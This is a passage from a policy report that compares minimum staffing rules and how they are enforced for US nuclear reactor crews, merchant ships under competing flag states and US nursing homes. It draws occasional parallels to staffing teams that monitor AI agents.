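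The NRC also exempted plants from work-hour limits during the 2020 pandemic, and it now wants standing relief for similar emergencies. The law firm Pillsbury describes a June 2026 proposal that would let a plant use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days, without repeated waivers, during events that force staff to stay on site. The crew would still meet the required number, but its members could work longer hours with less rest.

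### How a plant gets a smaller crew

An existing plant that wants a smaller crew than the table requires must ask the NRC for an exemption and show that the public would be about as safe as under the rule. The 2005 guidance gives reviewers 11 steps, from the plant's operating plans to an analysis of each task. The most important is validation, which uses performance tests to establish whether the proposed crew can run the plant safely.

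NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, used this kind of evidence to remove the shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew assess an accident. According to the 2026 guidance, NRC staff relied on a control room test, a task analysis and the design of the controls. They also noted that the reactor needed fewer operator actions and that the crew would have ample time to call for outside help. Their case for removing the engineer also depended partly on having a second senior operator in the room to help the supervisor.

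Part 53, a newer set of regulations for any type of reactor, makes this kind of review the normal procedure. The applicant proposes the number, positions and qualifications of its operators, and the NRC reviews the plan much as it would review an exemption. The plant must then maintain the approved level of staffing, according to the eCFR. The crew must still have access to someone with engineering expertise, a role the NRC once wanted filled on every shift, but that person can be on call off site. In that case, reviewers check how quickly they would answer a request for help.

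This is close to the arrangement suggested earlier for AI developers, in which each company proposes its own minimum staffing and a regulator can refuse it. NRC reviewers can watch a crew handle a simulated accident and judge the result against known limits for the reactor, but nobody has an equivalent test for a team that monitors AI agents.

### Whether automation justifies fewer people

The main argument for smaller crews is that many advanced reactors give operators longer to act after a fault, and colleagues longer to arrive. These reactors use gravity and natural convection for safety functions that older plants perform with pumps and valves. Automatic systems may also shut the reactor down safely without operator action. The NRC accepts that the existing table, written for large water-cooled reactors, could require too many or too few operators for a new design.

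Its 2005 guidance also warns that operators who take a less active part may be less ready to step in when needed, and that someone responsible for several reactors has to keep track of all of them and may face problems in two at once. Automation can also free operators to do maintenance, so a crew of three may not give the reactor their full attention.

Simulator tests don't settle the matter either. They show what a crew can do when it is awake and knows it is being watched, so the operators who slept on shift at Peach Bottom might well have passed one.

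Some of the newest proposals try to match the strictness of a rule to the harm an accident could do. Pillsbury describes one for microreactors, published in May 2026, that would let some owners design their own programme for controlling fatigue, drugs and alcohol. An owner could qualify by showing that, after an accident began, the radiation dose would stay within 1 rem even if no operator acted, which is a demanding condition.

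President Trump added to the pressure for change in May 2025, when he ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives the deadline as 23 November 2026 and reports plans for 21 proposed rules by July. One of them, on licensing, would let plants offer alternatives to fixed criteria without seeking exemptions. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* gives limits on temperature, pressure and dose as examples of these criteria, but not crew sizes. However, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calls exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", and the same complaint could apply to exemptions from the crew table. If the NRC extended this approach to crews, an existing plant could argue for a smaller crew without seeking an exemption.

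NRC staff have also proposed an overhaul of reactor inspections, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. If inspectors spent less time on site, a plant could more easily run short of operators without anyone noticing, even if the staffing table stayed the same.

### How much competition plants face

In much of the United States, a state commission sets electricity prices to cover a utility's approved costs, so customers pay the operators' wages. Elsewhere, a plant sells its electricity in a wholesale market, and the operators' wages reduce its profit.

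Licensed operators are a small expense for a nuclear plant. In a hypothetical example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day. If keeping four operators on shift around the clock takes 20 people, and each costs $250,000 a year, the plant spends $5 million a year on them, or a little over five days' sales.

A plant has more reason to break the rule on a day when an operator is missing and it would otherwise have to close. Leaving accidents aside, if the only penalty were a fine of $1.25 million, as at Peach Bottom, the plant would gain by running short unless the chance of detection were above 77%. If detection led to a shutdown costing $250 million, a chance of about 0.4% would be enough to deter it, so a regulator with the power to close the plant can deter violations even if it would miss most of them.

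A month's closure would cost this reactor about $29 million in sales, but it would not give rival plants a lasting lead. All plants sell the same electricity, so a reactor that runs with too few operators doesn't permanently win customers from its neighbours. An AI developer may expect a month's delay to cost it much more than a month's sales, so the same penalty might not deter it.

The NRC's rules also apply to every other US reactor. Gas plants and wind farms compete with reactors but don't have to employ licensed reactor crews, so a struggling reactor owner has a reason to ask for lighter rules. An owner who cheated would put the whole plant at risk to save a small part of its costs.

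The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom are poor evidence that competition erodes staffing. The plant's owner was a regulated utility, and it saved no wages because it paid the operators while they slept. Supervisors who knew about the sleeping still let it go on for months.

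## Merchant ships: crew minimums set by competing flag states

Shipowners, unlike US reactor owners, can choose their regulator. Every merchant ship sails under the law of the country that registers it, known as its flag state, and many countries register ships for foreign owners. The flag state sets the smallest crew the ship may sail with, so an owner who dislikes one country's minimum can try registering the ship in another.

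A ship can be owned in one country, registered in another and trade between several others. Professional Mariner's *Sinking off Scotland leads to questions about watch system* describes the *Jambo*, a small cargo ship that sank with 3,300 tons of zinc concentrate on board. German companies owned and managed the ship, but it flew the flag of Cyprus and traded between Sweden, the Baltic ports, England and Ireland.

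### How a ship gets its minimum

SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, makes each government responsible for the crews of ships under its flag. Regulation 14 of chapter V requires those ships to be "sufficiently and efficiently" manned but sets no crew numbers. In November 2011, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted Resolution A.1047(27), *Principles of Minimum Safe Manning*, whose annexes cover how to determine the minimum crew and who is responsible for what. IMO only recommends that governments follow these principles.

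The owner assesses the work on board, from navigation and mooring to maintenance and emergencies, and proposes a crew. The flag state reviews the proposal and may ask for changes. It then issues a minimum safe manning document, a certificate listing how many people of each rank and qualification the ship must carry. The document stays on board, where an inspector can compare it with the crew.

The Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning* notes that no mathematical formula converts the guidelines into a crew size. Under the guidelines, governments should consider the people needed at peak workload, but two governments could assess the same ship and reach different numbers.

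The procedure resembles the NRC's Part 53, except that a shipowner can respond to a refusal by taking the ship elsewhere.

### Where competition enters

Owners compete on crew cost because it is one of the few costs they can control. Suppose a small cargo ship earns $4,000 a day and a third officer costs $50,000 a year. Officers take long leaves, so the owner has to employ about two people to keep one on board. The extra position costs $100,000 a year, or 25 days' earnings, compared with a little over five days' sales for the whole licensed crew of the hypothetical reactor in the previous section. A rival that sails without a third officer could charge about 7% less for the same cargo and earn the same profit.

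Flag states compete for these owners because registries charge fees. In this example, a registry that requires a third officer might charge $10,000 a year. Even if it waived that fee, the owner would still save $90,000 by moving to a registry that charged the same fee and accepted two officers. AI regulators could face the same difficulty if developers can choose where to operate.

It is harder to establish how far this competition lowers crew numbers in practice. For *A Culture of Adjustment* (2020), a World Maritime University study, Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues interviewed 81 people, including seafarers, port inspectors and shipowners' representatives. They found that flag states mostly did not follow the IMO's detailed principles when setting minimums, and they called insufficient manning the root cause of rest violations. Competition for owners could explain why flag states did not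 follow the principles, but so could a shortage of qualified reviewers at the registries.

Competition between flag states can't explain every case either. *Fatigue another inconvenient truth*, published by the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions, cites a US Coast Guard investigation of the *El Faro* that found violations of the rest rules and methods of adjusting records. The ship flew the US flag on a domestic route closed to foreign ships, so its owner could not have moved it to a cheaper registry and kept the route.

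### Two watchkeepers and 168 hours

The weakness of these minimums is clearest on a small ship where two officers, often the master and one mate, take turns on the bridge. They work six hours on and six hours off, so each stands 12 hours of watch a day, or 84 a week. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Hours of rest* gives the international minimum as 77 hours' rest in any seven days. An officer may therefore work at most 91 of the week's 168 hours, which leaves seven hours for all duties other than the watch.

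| Per week | Two watchkeepers | Three watchkeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Rota | Six hours on, six off | Four hours on, eight off |
| Watch for each officer | 84 hours | 56 hours |
| Most work the rest rule allows each officer | 91 hours | 91 hours |
| Left for each officer's other work | 7 hours | 35 hours |
| Left for all officers together | 14 hours | 105 hours |

Those seven hours have to cover port calls, cargo, drills, maintenance and paperwork. That might be enough on a long ocean crossing, but the *Jambo* usually spent one to three days at sea and then one or two in port. If such a ship makes three port calls a week and each takes three hours of an officer's time outside the watch, the officer is already two hours over the limit. Officers don't navigate in port, but they often keep the same rota there to supervise cargo.

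The daily rules make even the seven hours hard to use. An officer must have at least ten hours' rest in any 24, in no more than two periods, one of them at least six hours long. An officer who works for an hour in the middle of a six-hour rest period still has 11 hours off that day, but the two longest periods add up to only eight and a half hours, which breaks the rule.

The Maritime Labour Convention, the main treaty on seafarers' working conditions, lets a flag state choose between a limit on work and a minimum amount of rest. This rota is legal under the rest rule, but governments could have ruled it out by applying the work limit of 72 hours a week, which the two officers would exceed by 12 hours on watch alone.

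The master can suspend the schedule when the ship's immediate safety requires it, and governments can allow as little as 70 hours' rest a week for up to two weeks at a time. The lower limit would double the officer's spare working time to 14 hours a week, but the extra seven would come out of sleep and leisure.

A ship can carry everyone its safe manning certificate requires and still have more work than its crew can legally do. Part of the problem is that the certificate sets the number of people and a separate rule limits their hours, but nobody has to show that the crew can finish a busy week's work within those limits. An AI developer could create the same problem by requiring two people at a monitoring desk and also giving them incident reports to write and new staff to train.

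### Officers asleep on the bridge

The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004) examined collisions, near collisions and groundings caused by poor watchkeeping between 1994 and 2003. It recommended that the British maritime agency raise fatigue on the bridge with the IMO. In its report on the *Jambo*, the branch estimated that absent or incapacitated watchkeepers cause more than six groundings a year in UK waters. Incapacity can also mean illness or drink, so fatigue doesn't account for all of these.

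The Nautical Institute's *6 On/6 Off watchkeeping = fatigue* (2013) summarises one grounding that the branch investigated. A small cargo ship had two watchkeepers, and one relieved the other at midnight. The officer taking over sent the lookout below, as was usual on that ship, and fell asleep. Somebody had switched off the bridge alarm, which is meant to sound if the officer stops responding. The ship continued at 11.5 knots for more than an hour, covering over 20 kilometres, before it ran aground.

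*Maritime safety awareness case study*, from Australia's maritime safety regulator (AMSA), describes a Canadian case in which a tug's mate working the same rota fell asleep on watch. A second person was on watch but was not stationed on the bridge and couldn't get there in time. The tug ran aground, spilled about 110,000 litres of diesel through its breached hull, and sank. A minimum of two people on watch gives little protection unless it also specifies where they must be, as the NRC's rules do for reactor operators.

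Governments began to require bridge alarms in 2009, which could have made a lone officer safer without adding to the crew. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) counts 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents since then. In 20 of them, the officer had been alone in darkness or poor visibility, the alarm was off, or both. The alarm has therefore not been a reliable substitute for a second person, partly because crews can turn it off. Because the figures cover only ships that had accidents, they can't show how much a third officer would reduce the risk.

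### What crews write down

Seafarers have to record their hours of work or rest, so in principle an inspector could tell from the records that a crew was too small. Baumler and colleagues found that false records were widespread. Of the seafarers they interviewed, 17 (85%) blamed the false entries on having too few crew, especially during port work and on rotas of six hours on, six hours off. Those figures imply a sample of only about 20 seafarers, which is too small to estimate how common the practice is.

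*Quantifying an Inconvenient Truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) later analysed a much larger survey, with 6,304 valid responses from seafarers of 113 nationalities, collected between June and December 2022. The questionnaire was anonymous and used the word "adjustment" instead of "falsification" to keep the tone neutral.

Among those who answered, 88.3% said they exceeded the limits at least once a month, and 16.5% did so more than ten times. Only 31.6% said they never adjusted their records. The average working week was 74.9 hours, which leaves room for the required 77 hours of weekly rest, so many of the breaches probably come from short periods of heavy work. The IMO's guidelines tell governments to consider these peak workloads when they set crew minimums.

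The respondents volunteered, so seafarers who are angry about fatigue may have been more likely to take part. A charity set up by the International Transport Workers' Federation, a global union body, paid for the research, though the researchers report that it did not interfere. However, in two earlier surveys with different samples and questions, most seafarers also reported keeping inaccurate records. Nautilus Federation cites one from 2006 in which 37.3% of participants did not under-record their hours, and another from 2016 in which 31% said they never broke the recording rules.

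Datamar News' *Three-Year Study Exposes Gaps in Work/Rest Compliance at Sea* reports that Bhatia later compared the survey with data from more than 16,000 port inspections, which showed high rates of compliance, and argued that these results create a "false narrative at policy levels". An inspector sees one ship's papers on one day, so an inspection and a survey measure different things. But if crews kept honest records, breaches that most of them commit every month should often appear in those papers.

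### Why crews take part

The rest rules protect the same seafarers who falsify the records. In the survey, 80.2% said they adjusted records to avoid trouble at inspections, 75% to avoid problems with their company, and 31.1% for reasons involving money. A ship that fails an inspection may be late for its next cargo, and many seafarers work on short contracts that the company does not have to renew.

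Only about half of the respondents told their company about breaches, and they said that companies added crew in 22.4% of cases. According to Datamar News, companies questioned the records of 66.7% and explicitly told 49.1% to adjust them. An officer who records the true hours therefore risks an argument with the company and will probably have the same workload the next week.

Recording software warns the user when an entry breaks the limits. The warning could help a master plan the next day's work, but Baumler and colleagues heard that crews also use it to find entries that will pass.

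The penalty also falls on the wrong behaviour. If an inspector learns of a breach mainly from the crew's own records, a crew that reports its hours honestly is more likely to get into trouble than one that works the same hours and lies. Falsifying records costs a firm almost nothing and lowers *p*, the chance of detection in the earlier condition for when a firm keeps a rule. A larger fine could therefore lead to more careful falsification before it led to larger crews.

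### What port inspectors can see

Under port state control, a country can inspect foreign ships that call at its ports and detain the dangerous ones. This is the main outside check on lax flag states. The inspecting country has a reason to care about safety, since a ship that runs aground may spill fuel on its coast.

Port state inspectors can easily check whether a ship's crew matches its safe manning document. The flag state sets the crew numbers in that document, so inspectors can't easily challenge them and normally accept a crew that meets them. A port state can therefore stop a ship from sailing with one officer when the document requires two, but it has much less power to act when the document should have required three.

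Inspectors can also detect an undersized crew by checking rest hours. Paris MoU's *Guidelines on ILO MLC 2006* (2026), for inspectors in Europe and Canada, include the table of working arrangements and the records of work or rest among the documents to examine. But Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 port inspectors for *Context matters* and found that first inspections seldom went beyond reading documents.

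To catch a false entry, an inspector has to compare it with something else. A rest record might show the mate asleep at 2 a.m. when the ship's log shows him helping to moor. The inspectors said crews are skilled at making such records agree. Inspectors also have little time and face pressure to put technical faults ahead of fatigue. They generally need clear grounds for suspicion to go beyond the initial check, which they don't get from tidy paperwork. Crews would find it harder to match their entries to a record that somebody else made for another purpose, which is why US regulators turned to payroll data for nursing homes.

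Inspectors find more deficiencies when they are told to look for them. In late 2024, port authorities in the Asia-Pacific region ran a campaign on seafarers' wages and contracts. Tokyo MOU's *Report of the 2024 Concentrated Inspection Campaign CIC on Crew Wages* gives a deficiency rate of 12%, compared with 2.7% for the same topics a year earlier. Conditions on the ships are unlikely to have worsened that much in a year. Missing contracts are easier to spot than false rest hours, so a campaign on rest hours might achieve less unless inspectors also learned how to cross-check records.

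### Replies from owners and flag states

Shipowners acknowledge the problem. *HTW 12* (2026), by the large shipowners' association BIMCO, calls fatigue a longstanding concern and supports the IMO's decision to review the rules. BIMCO adds that many people find the rules hard to apply consistently in practice, and it wants changes that don't create unnecessary administrative work. According to the Nautilus Federation's *Systemic failures in work and rest hours regulations putting lives at risk*, shipowners' representatives in the 2020 study went further and agreed with the other participants that crewing levels were unrealistic.

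An owner could hold that view and still sail with two officers, because a company that added a third on its own would pay the $100,000 in the earlier example while its rivals did not. That disadvantage is a good argument for a common minimum, but it does not excuse telling a crew to falsify its hours.

Some people in the industry object to adding crew to every ship. Ship Management International's *MarinePALS CEO calls for realistic review of manning scales* reports that Captain Chawla, who runs a maritime company and spent 17 years at sea, wants the IMO to examine honestly how workload, fatigue and crew size are linked, but does not ask for a blanket increase. The seven-hour calculation suggests that a ship with two officers may cope on long crossings, so a minimum that took account of port calls would be better targeted than an extra officer on every ship.

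Flag states can reply that their rules already require this. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Merchant Shipping Notice 1868 Amendment 1* calls for a crew that can perform all its duties within scheduled hours "without risk of breaching minimum hours of rest". Barbados Maritime Ship Registry's *Bulletin 011* (2026) cites the IMO's principles and the Maritime Labour Convention, so a registry that takes foreign owners can have the same written standards. Under either, much depends on whether the flag state tests the owner's workload estimate. A flag state that asked for the previous year's port calls and did the calculation above would find many of the failures before the ship sailed.

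### The IMO's review

In June 2025, the IMO decided to review its provisions on fatigue and on hours of work and rest, aiming to finish in 2027. According to the IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), another IMO committee had already identified "significant limitations" in what port inspections could do about rest hours and crew levels. The review began in February 2026, nearly 22 years after the British study recommended taking fatigue to the IMO. The IMO had revised its manning principles in the meantime, but they remained recommendations.

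A group coordinated by the UK is examining the existing rules, how well governments apply them, and the causes of fatigue. It will report to a meeting in 2027, and will propose improvements only "if time permitted". BIMCO expects the work to cover crewing levels, but the IMO has not committed to changing the manning resolution. Several delegations wanted evidence on the scale of the problem before considering new rules. ILO (2025), a resolution on rest hours and manning from the UN's labour agency, adds pressure. The agency is responsible for the Maritime Labour Convention, which may also need amending.

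The governments that would have to agree on a binding minimum include the flag states that compete for ships. At the February meeting, the Cook Islands and the Marshall Islands, which both register foreign-owned ships, questioned whether a drafting group should handle such a large task and suggested a working group instead. They said they weren't playing down the subject, and the objection may have been purely procedural. But a registry that attracts owners by allowing small crews could lose business under a common minimum.

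Port states could do part of this work without waiting for flag states. Baumler and colleagues recommend treating a two-watch rota as sufficient grounds for a detailed inspection, because in practice it is incompatible with the rest rules. Inspectors could then look further without first proving that anyone had lied, and they would find the rota in the table of working arrangements they already ask for.

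## United States nursing homes: payroll records and a repealed federal minimum

US nursing homes once wrote their own staffing records, which gave regulators the same problem that port inspectors have with ships. In 2016 regulators began collecting payroll data, which let researchers measure how far reported staffing differed from actual staffing. In 2024 the federal government adopted a staffing minimum that it could have checked against this data, but it repealed the minimum before any home had to comply.

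The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates nursing homes. It oversees Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and Medicaid, the one for people with low incomes. One or the other is the main payer for about three-quarters of residents. State inspectors visit each home roughly once a year on CMS's behalf.

### Payroll records in place of self-reports

Under the older system, a home reported its own staffing for the two weeks before its annual inspection. KFF Health News found that homes sometimes anticipated the visit and could bring in extra staff for it. Regulators rarely audited the figures, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019).

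The replacement is the Payroll-Based Journal, which homes have used since July 2016. *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks* explains that homes submit each worker's ID number, job type, status as an employee or contractor, and hours worked each day. These hours must come from payroll and contract records that CMS can audit. To report a night shift that nobody worked, a home would also have to falsify its pay records or risk an auditor finding the mismatch. An outsider would need a comparable record from an AI developer to check who was on duty there.

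Payroll data can misstate the hours of salaried staff, though about four in five nursing home employees are paid by the hour. It also may not separate work from paid leave. It can't show what staff did during a shift, so the operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom would have appeared in it as a full crew.

### What the first year of data showed

Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski compared the two systems in *Health Affairs* in 2019. They used payroll data from 15,399 homes for April 2017 to March 2018, as McKnight's reported in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. About 70% of homes had reported more total staffing under the old system than their payrolls showed. The gap was widest at for-profit homes, but HealthDay (2019) notes that payroll hours were lower than reported hours, on average, for every type of staff and owner.

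Some of this gap may be innocent, because the two systems covered different periods and counted hours differently. An official of the American Health Care Association, the main industry group, likened the comparison to one between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Critics also said that the payroll system left out meal breaks and some overtime by salaried staff. These objections apply less to patterns within the payroll data, where the definitions stay the same from day to day.

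Staffing fell most clearly at weekends. Registered nurses, who have the most training, worked 17 minutes less per resident on a weekend day than on a weekday. The drop was nine minutes for licensed practical nurses, who train for about a year, and 12 minutes for aides. (Vanderbilt's release words these figures as levels, but they make sense only as drops.) In a home with 100 residents, these drops total about 63 staff hours a day, or eight shifts. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found a similar pattern in a similar set of homes, with total staffing 17% lower at weekends and registered nurse staffing 38% lower.

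Stevenson told KFF Health News that residents have to dress, bathe and eat every day, so their needs barely change at the weekend. David Gifford of the American Health Care Association disagreed, saying that homes run fewer activities then and more relatives are around. Relatives can help with a meal, but they can't replace registered nurses, the group whose hours fell most.

Geng and colleagues also compared each home's staffing with the level CMS expected given its residents' care needs. They found that 54% of homes reached the expected total on less than 20% of days, and 91% reached the expected level for registered nurses on less than 60% of days. CMS used these levels in its public ratings, but they had no legal force. The binding federal requirement was much lower: a registered nurse on site for eight hours a day. Although 96% of homes met it on at least 80% of days, a home at that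 threshold would still miss it on 73 days a year.

### Extra staff for the inspection

Nursing home staffing rises around inspections, even though inspectors don't announce their visits. Geng and colleagues found that it increased in the week before the inspection, peaked during it and then fell. In an earlier study, Huang and Hirth used daily records from Oklahoma for 2007 to 2012 and put the increase at 6.3%.

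Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured this response across nearly all US homes by comparing each home's inspection days with its ordinary days in the same month and on the same day of the week. At the peak, a home's nurses together worked 10.2 more hours a day and its aides 6.6 more, about two extra shifts in total. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients and temporarily discharged 4% more, mostly to hospitals, which raised the ratio of staff to residents without any hiring. Staff hours returned to normal or slightly below the day after the inspectors left.

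A minimum written as a ratio encourages this second response, because a firm can meet it by reducing the work for a few days. An AI developer required to keep a minimum ratio of monitors to AI agents could pause some agents during an auditor's visit.

Chen and Dillender found that inspection ratings still identified the better homes. Staying in a highly rated home lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by about 5% relative to the average. Inspections can therefore rank homes reasonably well even when all of them look better than usual, but compliance with a legal minimum depends on a home's actual staffing level.

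*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) shows that a nursing home has almost no chance of another routine inspection for about 35 weeks after the last one. Homes reduce staffing and other care during that period and increase them as the next inspection approaches, and more patients die when effort is low. In the paper's model, the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. Making the dates unpredictable would save about 10% more lives, the same gain as inspecting 10% more often, although regulators would have slightly less up-to-date information about each home.

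### Ratings instead of enforcement

CMS could have used the daily data to identify every home that broke the existing federal rule, but it chose to publish ratings and alert inspectors instead. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, found that CMS did not use the payroll data to enforce the daily requirements, and that 65% of the days on which homes fell short in 2018 were on weekends. CMS did begin sending states lists of homes with suspicious weekend staffing so that inspectors could visit on weekends, according to the law firm Bricker Graydon's *CMS directive orders state agencies to increase weekend surveys*.

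In 2018 CMS also gave the lowest staffing rating, one star, to any home with at least seven days in a quarter on which no registered nurse worked. After the announcement, 27% fewer homes reported such days, according to HHS OIG. But 7% more homes reported days on which a registered nurse worked less than the required eight hours. The penalty applied only to days with no registered nurse, so a home could avoid it by bringing one in for an hour. The change may still have helped residents, and it came from a public rating alone.

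### The 2024 minimum in a home with 100 residents

Federal law already required homes to have "sufficient" staff, as well as a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day and a licensed nurse at all times. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (2026) observes that nearly four decades after Congress first required sufficient staff, sufficiency remains hard to define, measure and enforce. The two fixed requirements don't increase with the size of the home. With a full-time director of nursing, they come to about 30 nursing hours a day, or 18 minutes per resident in a home of 100 and nine minutes in a home of 200.

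In May 2024, CMS replaced these numbers with a ratio in *Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024). The table applies the ratio to a home with 100 residents.

| Staff | Hours per resident per day | Hours a day for 100 residents | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses, at least | 0.55 | 55 | 6.9 |
| Nurse aides, at least | 2.45 | 245 | 30.6 |
| Any nursing staff | 0.48 | 48 | 6.0 |
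| Total | 3.48 | 348 | 43.5 |

If each employee works 32 hours a week, as in the earlier calculation, the home needs about 76 people, with an average of 14.5 on duty at a time. Hospital ratios apply to each shift, but this rule counted hours over the whole day, so a home could have met the total with 25 people in the daytime and very few at night. To prevent the most severe shortages, the rule also required a registered nurse on site around the clock.

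The total was a compromise. CMS had previously recommended 4.1 hours, according to Altarum's *Nursing Home Staffing Trends and the Covid-19 Pandemic*, which would have meant 62 more hours a day in this home. The average home in Williams and colleagues' data already provided 3.85 hours, but National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Federal Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (2024) reports that CMS expected staffing to rise in more than 79% of homes. Many homes can fall below the total even when the average is above it, and a home can exceed the total while having too few registered nurses or aides.

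CMS gave urban homes until May 2026 to meet the total staffing minimum and until May 2027 to meet the separate minimums for registered nurses and aides. Rural homes had until 2027 and 2029, respectively. Homes could also seek a hardship exemption if they met several conditions, including a local supply of nursing staff at least 20% below the national average, according to NRHA's *Minimum staffing standards final rule summary* (2024).

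### The industry's case

Holly Harmon of the American Health Care Association said the rule required homes to hire 100,000 caregivers "that simply don't exist", as Span reports in *These 3 policy moves are likely to change health care*. She argued that the rule would have forced homes to turn residents away or close. The risk of closure is a serious objection in remote areas, where the nearest alternative may be hours from a resident's family.

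The other objection was cost, because the rule came with no new funding. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) estimates that removing it saves $55.1 billion over ten years. That is about $367,000 a year for each of roughly 15,000 homes. The median home had revenue of $8.6 million in 2019, according to TechTarget, so the rule would have cost an average home around 4% of its revenue. Homes with the fewest staff would have paid much more. CMS also expects the repeal to cost Medicare $3.3 billion over the same period.

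The cost estimate also shows how expensive it is to prevent substitution. CMS attributes $33.0 billion of the savings, or 60%, to the separate minimums for registered nurses and aides, and only $17.5 billion to the overall minimum of 3.48 hours.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that the rule could save 13,000 lives a year, according to Span. The rule never took effect, so nobody can check that estimate against actual results.

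### Courts, Congress and the repeal

The American Health Care Association and others sued, and on 7 April 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas struck down both the minimum staffing hours and the requirement for a round-the-clock nurse (*Judgment*, 2025). KFF's *Texas Judge Overturns Controversial Nursing Facility Staffing Rule* (2025) quotes the court as saying that CMS could not "eliminate consideration of a facility's nursing 'needs'" when it set a minimum. Congress had required nursing homes to meet residents' needs, and in the court's view a uniform minimum ignored them. A second court, in Iowa, ruled against the same provisions in June.

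Under the Texas reasoning, if a law starts with a general duty to staff adequately, that vague wording may limit an agency's power to add a minimum number later, unless the legislature has clearly authorised it to set figures.

On 4 July 2025 Congress barred CMS from enforcing the minimums until 30 September 2034. CMS repealed them in December, effective 2 February 2026, and restored the eight-hour rule for registered nurses. It cited the court rulings, Congress's delay and the difficulty of recruiting in rural and tribal areas. It now describes the minimums as "one-size-fits-all", although its own rule had included different deadlines and an exemption.

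Lobbying may also have contributed to the repeal. The New Republic's *Trump Screwed Over Nursing Homes After Essentially Accepting Bribes* cites a *New York Times* report that nursing home executives gave about $4.8 million to a group supporting President Trump, beginning in August 2025, and that some of the largest donors met him that month to ask for the repeal. The government stopped defending the rule in court less than a month later. A White House spokesperson dismissed the claims of corruption and called the repeal common sense. The donations can't explain Congress's nine-year delay of the rule, which came earlier, but they could help explain why CMS went on to repeal it.

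The repeal kept a duty for each home to assess its own staffing needs, as the industry group VHCA notes in *CMS Issues Rule Repealing Minimum Staffing Mandate*. It also kept a requirement for states to report how much Medicaid money goes to care workers' pay. In November 2026 CMS proposed dropping the reporting requirement too, according to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026).

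Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal is sponsoring a bill to restore the 2024 minimum, though his co-sponsor expects a hard fight (Udoma, 2026, *CT members of Congress push to reinstate minimum staffing rule*). In October, Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee sought comments on new staffing standards and on requiring homes to spend a minimum share of public payments on direct care. *'Real Common Ground'* (Skilled Nursing News, 2026) quotes an executive at Saber Healthcare, a nursing home company, who supports other parts of their plan but opposes bringing back the 2024 rule.

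### How homes adapt to a state minimum

Thirty-five states and the District of Columbia have some staffing standards for nursing homes, and studies of those standards show what a federal minimum might have done. Jordan Matsudaira compared California homes that had to add staff to meet a higher state minimum with homes that already met it. The first group added staff, mainly aides, but he found little sign that patients did better.

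Min Chen and David Grabowski studied changes to staffing rules in California and Ohio and found that total nursing hours rose by about 5%. Because the rules counted an aide's hour the same as a nurse's, the share of work done by nurses fell. Homes also cut support staff, whose hours did not count. If a home dismisses a laundry worker and gives the washing to its aides, its nursing hours stay the same while residents get less care. The added hours still brought some benefit, as serious violations became less common and some health outcomes improved.

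The 2024 rule addressed the first kind of substitution with its separate minimums, but it did nothing about support staff. Payroll data would also have been less useful for support staff, because HHS OIG found that CMS had robust checks on the reported hours of nursing staff but nothing similar for other workers.

Tying payments to staffing levels can produce the same shift towards cheaper staff. *Alleviating Worker Shortages Through Targeted Subsidies* (Gandhi, Olenski and colleagues, 2024) studied a reform that did this with Medicaid payments. Homes increased their staffing substantially, but mostly in lower-wage jobs.

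### New York's first fines

A 2021 New York law requires nursing homes to provide an average of 3.5 hours of care per resident per day, including at least 2.2 from aides and 1.1 from licensed nurses. The state delayed the requirement from January to April 2022 because of staff shortages and issued no fines until February 2026, nearly four years after it took effect. It has since fined 45 homes more than $8 million, and about half of its roughly 600 homes fall short of the minimum, according to trade reports and federal data relayed in London Business News' *Trial Attorney David Oddo on the cost of nursing home neglect*.

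The penalty is $2,000 a day. A home with 100 residents that provides 3.3 hours of care per resident per day is 20 hours a day short of the minimum. At an assumed $30 an hour, it saves $600 a day in wages, so the penalty would easily deter it if it were certain to be fined. But if the state fines only 45 of about 300 homes that fall short, or 15%, the expected penalty is $300 a day, and the home saves money by understaffing and paying the occasional fine. More fines may follow, since the first two rounds cover violations only through 2023, but a manager who cut staff in 2022 could have left the job before the state issued the fine.

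New York could have calculated most homes' averages from federal payroll reports within months, so better records would not have solved this problem. The state's health commissioner says some counties had an acute labour shortage through 2024, which would make officials reluctant to punish homes there. Industry groups add that fines won't help homes that can't find workers.

### Rivals, payments or a shortage of nurses

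Some of the shortage is probably real. The repeal notice cites a projected national shortfall of 295,800 nurses, with larger gaps outside cities. But its projection of "just 63,720" full-time registered nurses in 2030 can't be right, because at the staffing levels in Williams and colleagues' data, the 1.2 million people living in nursing homes already need about 99,000 registered nurse shifts every day.

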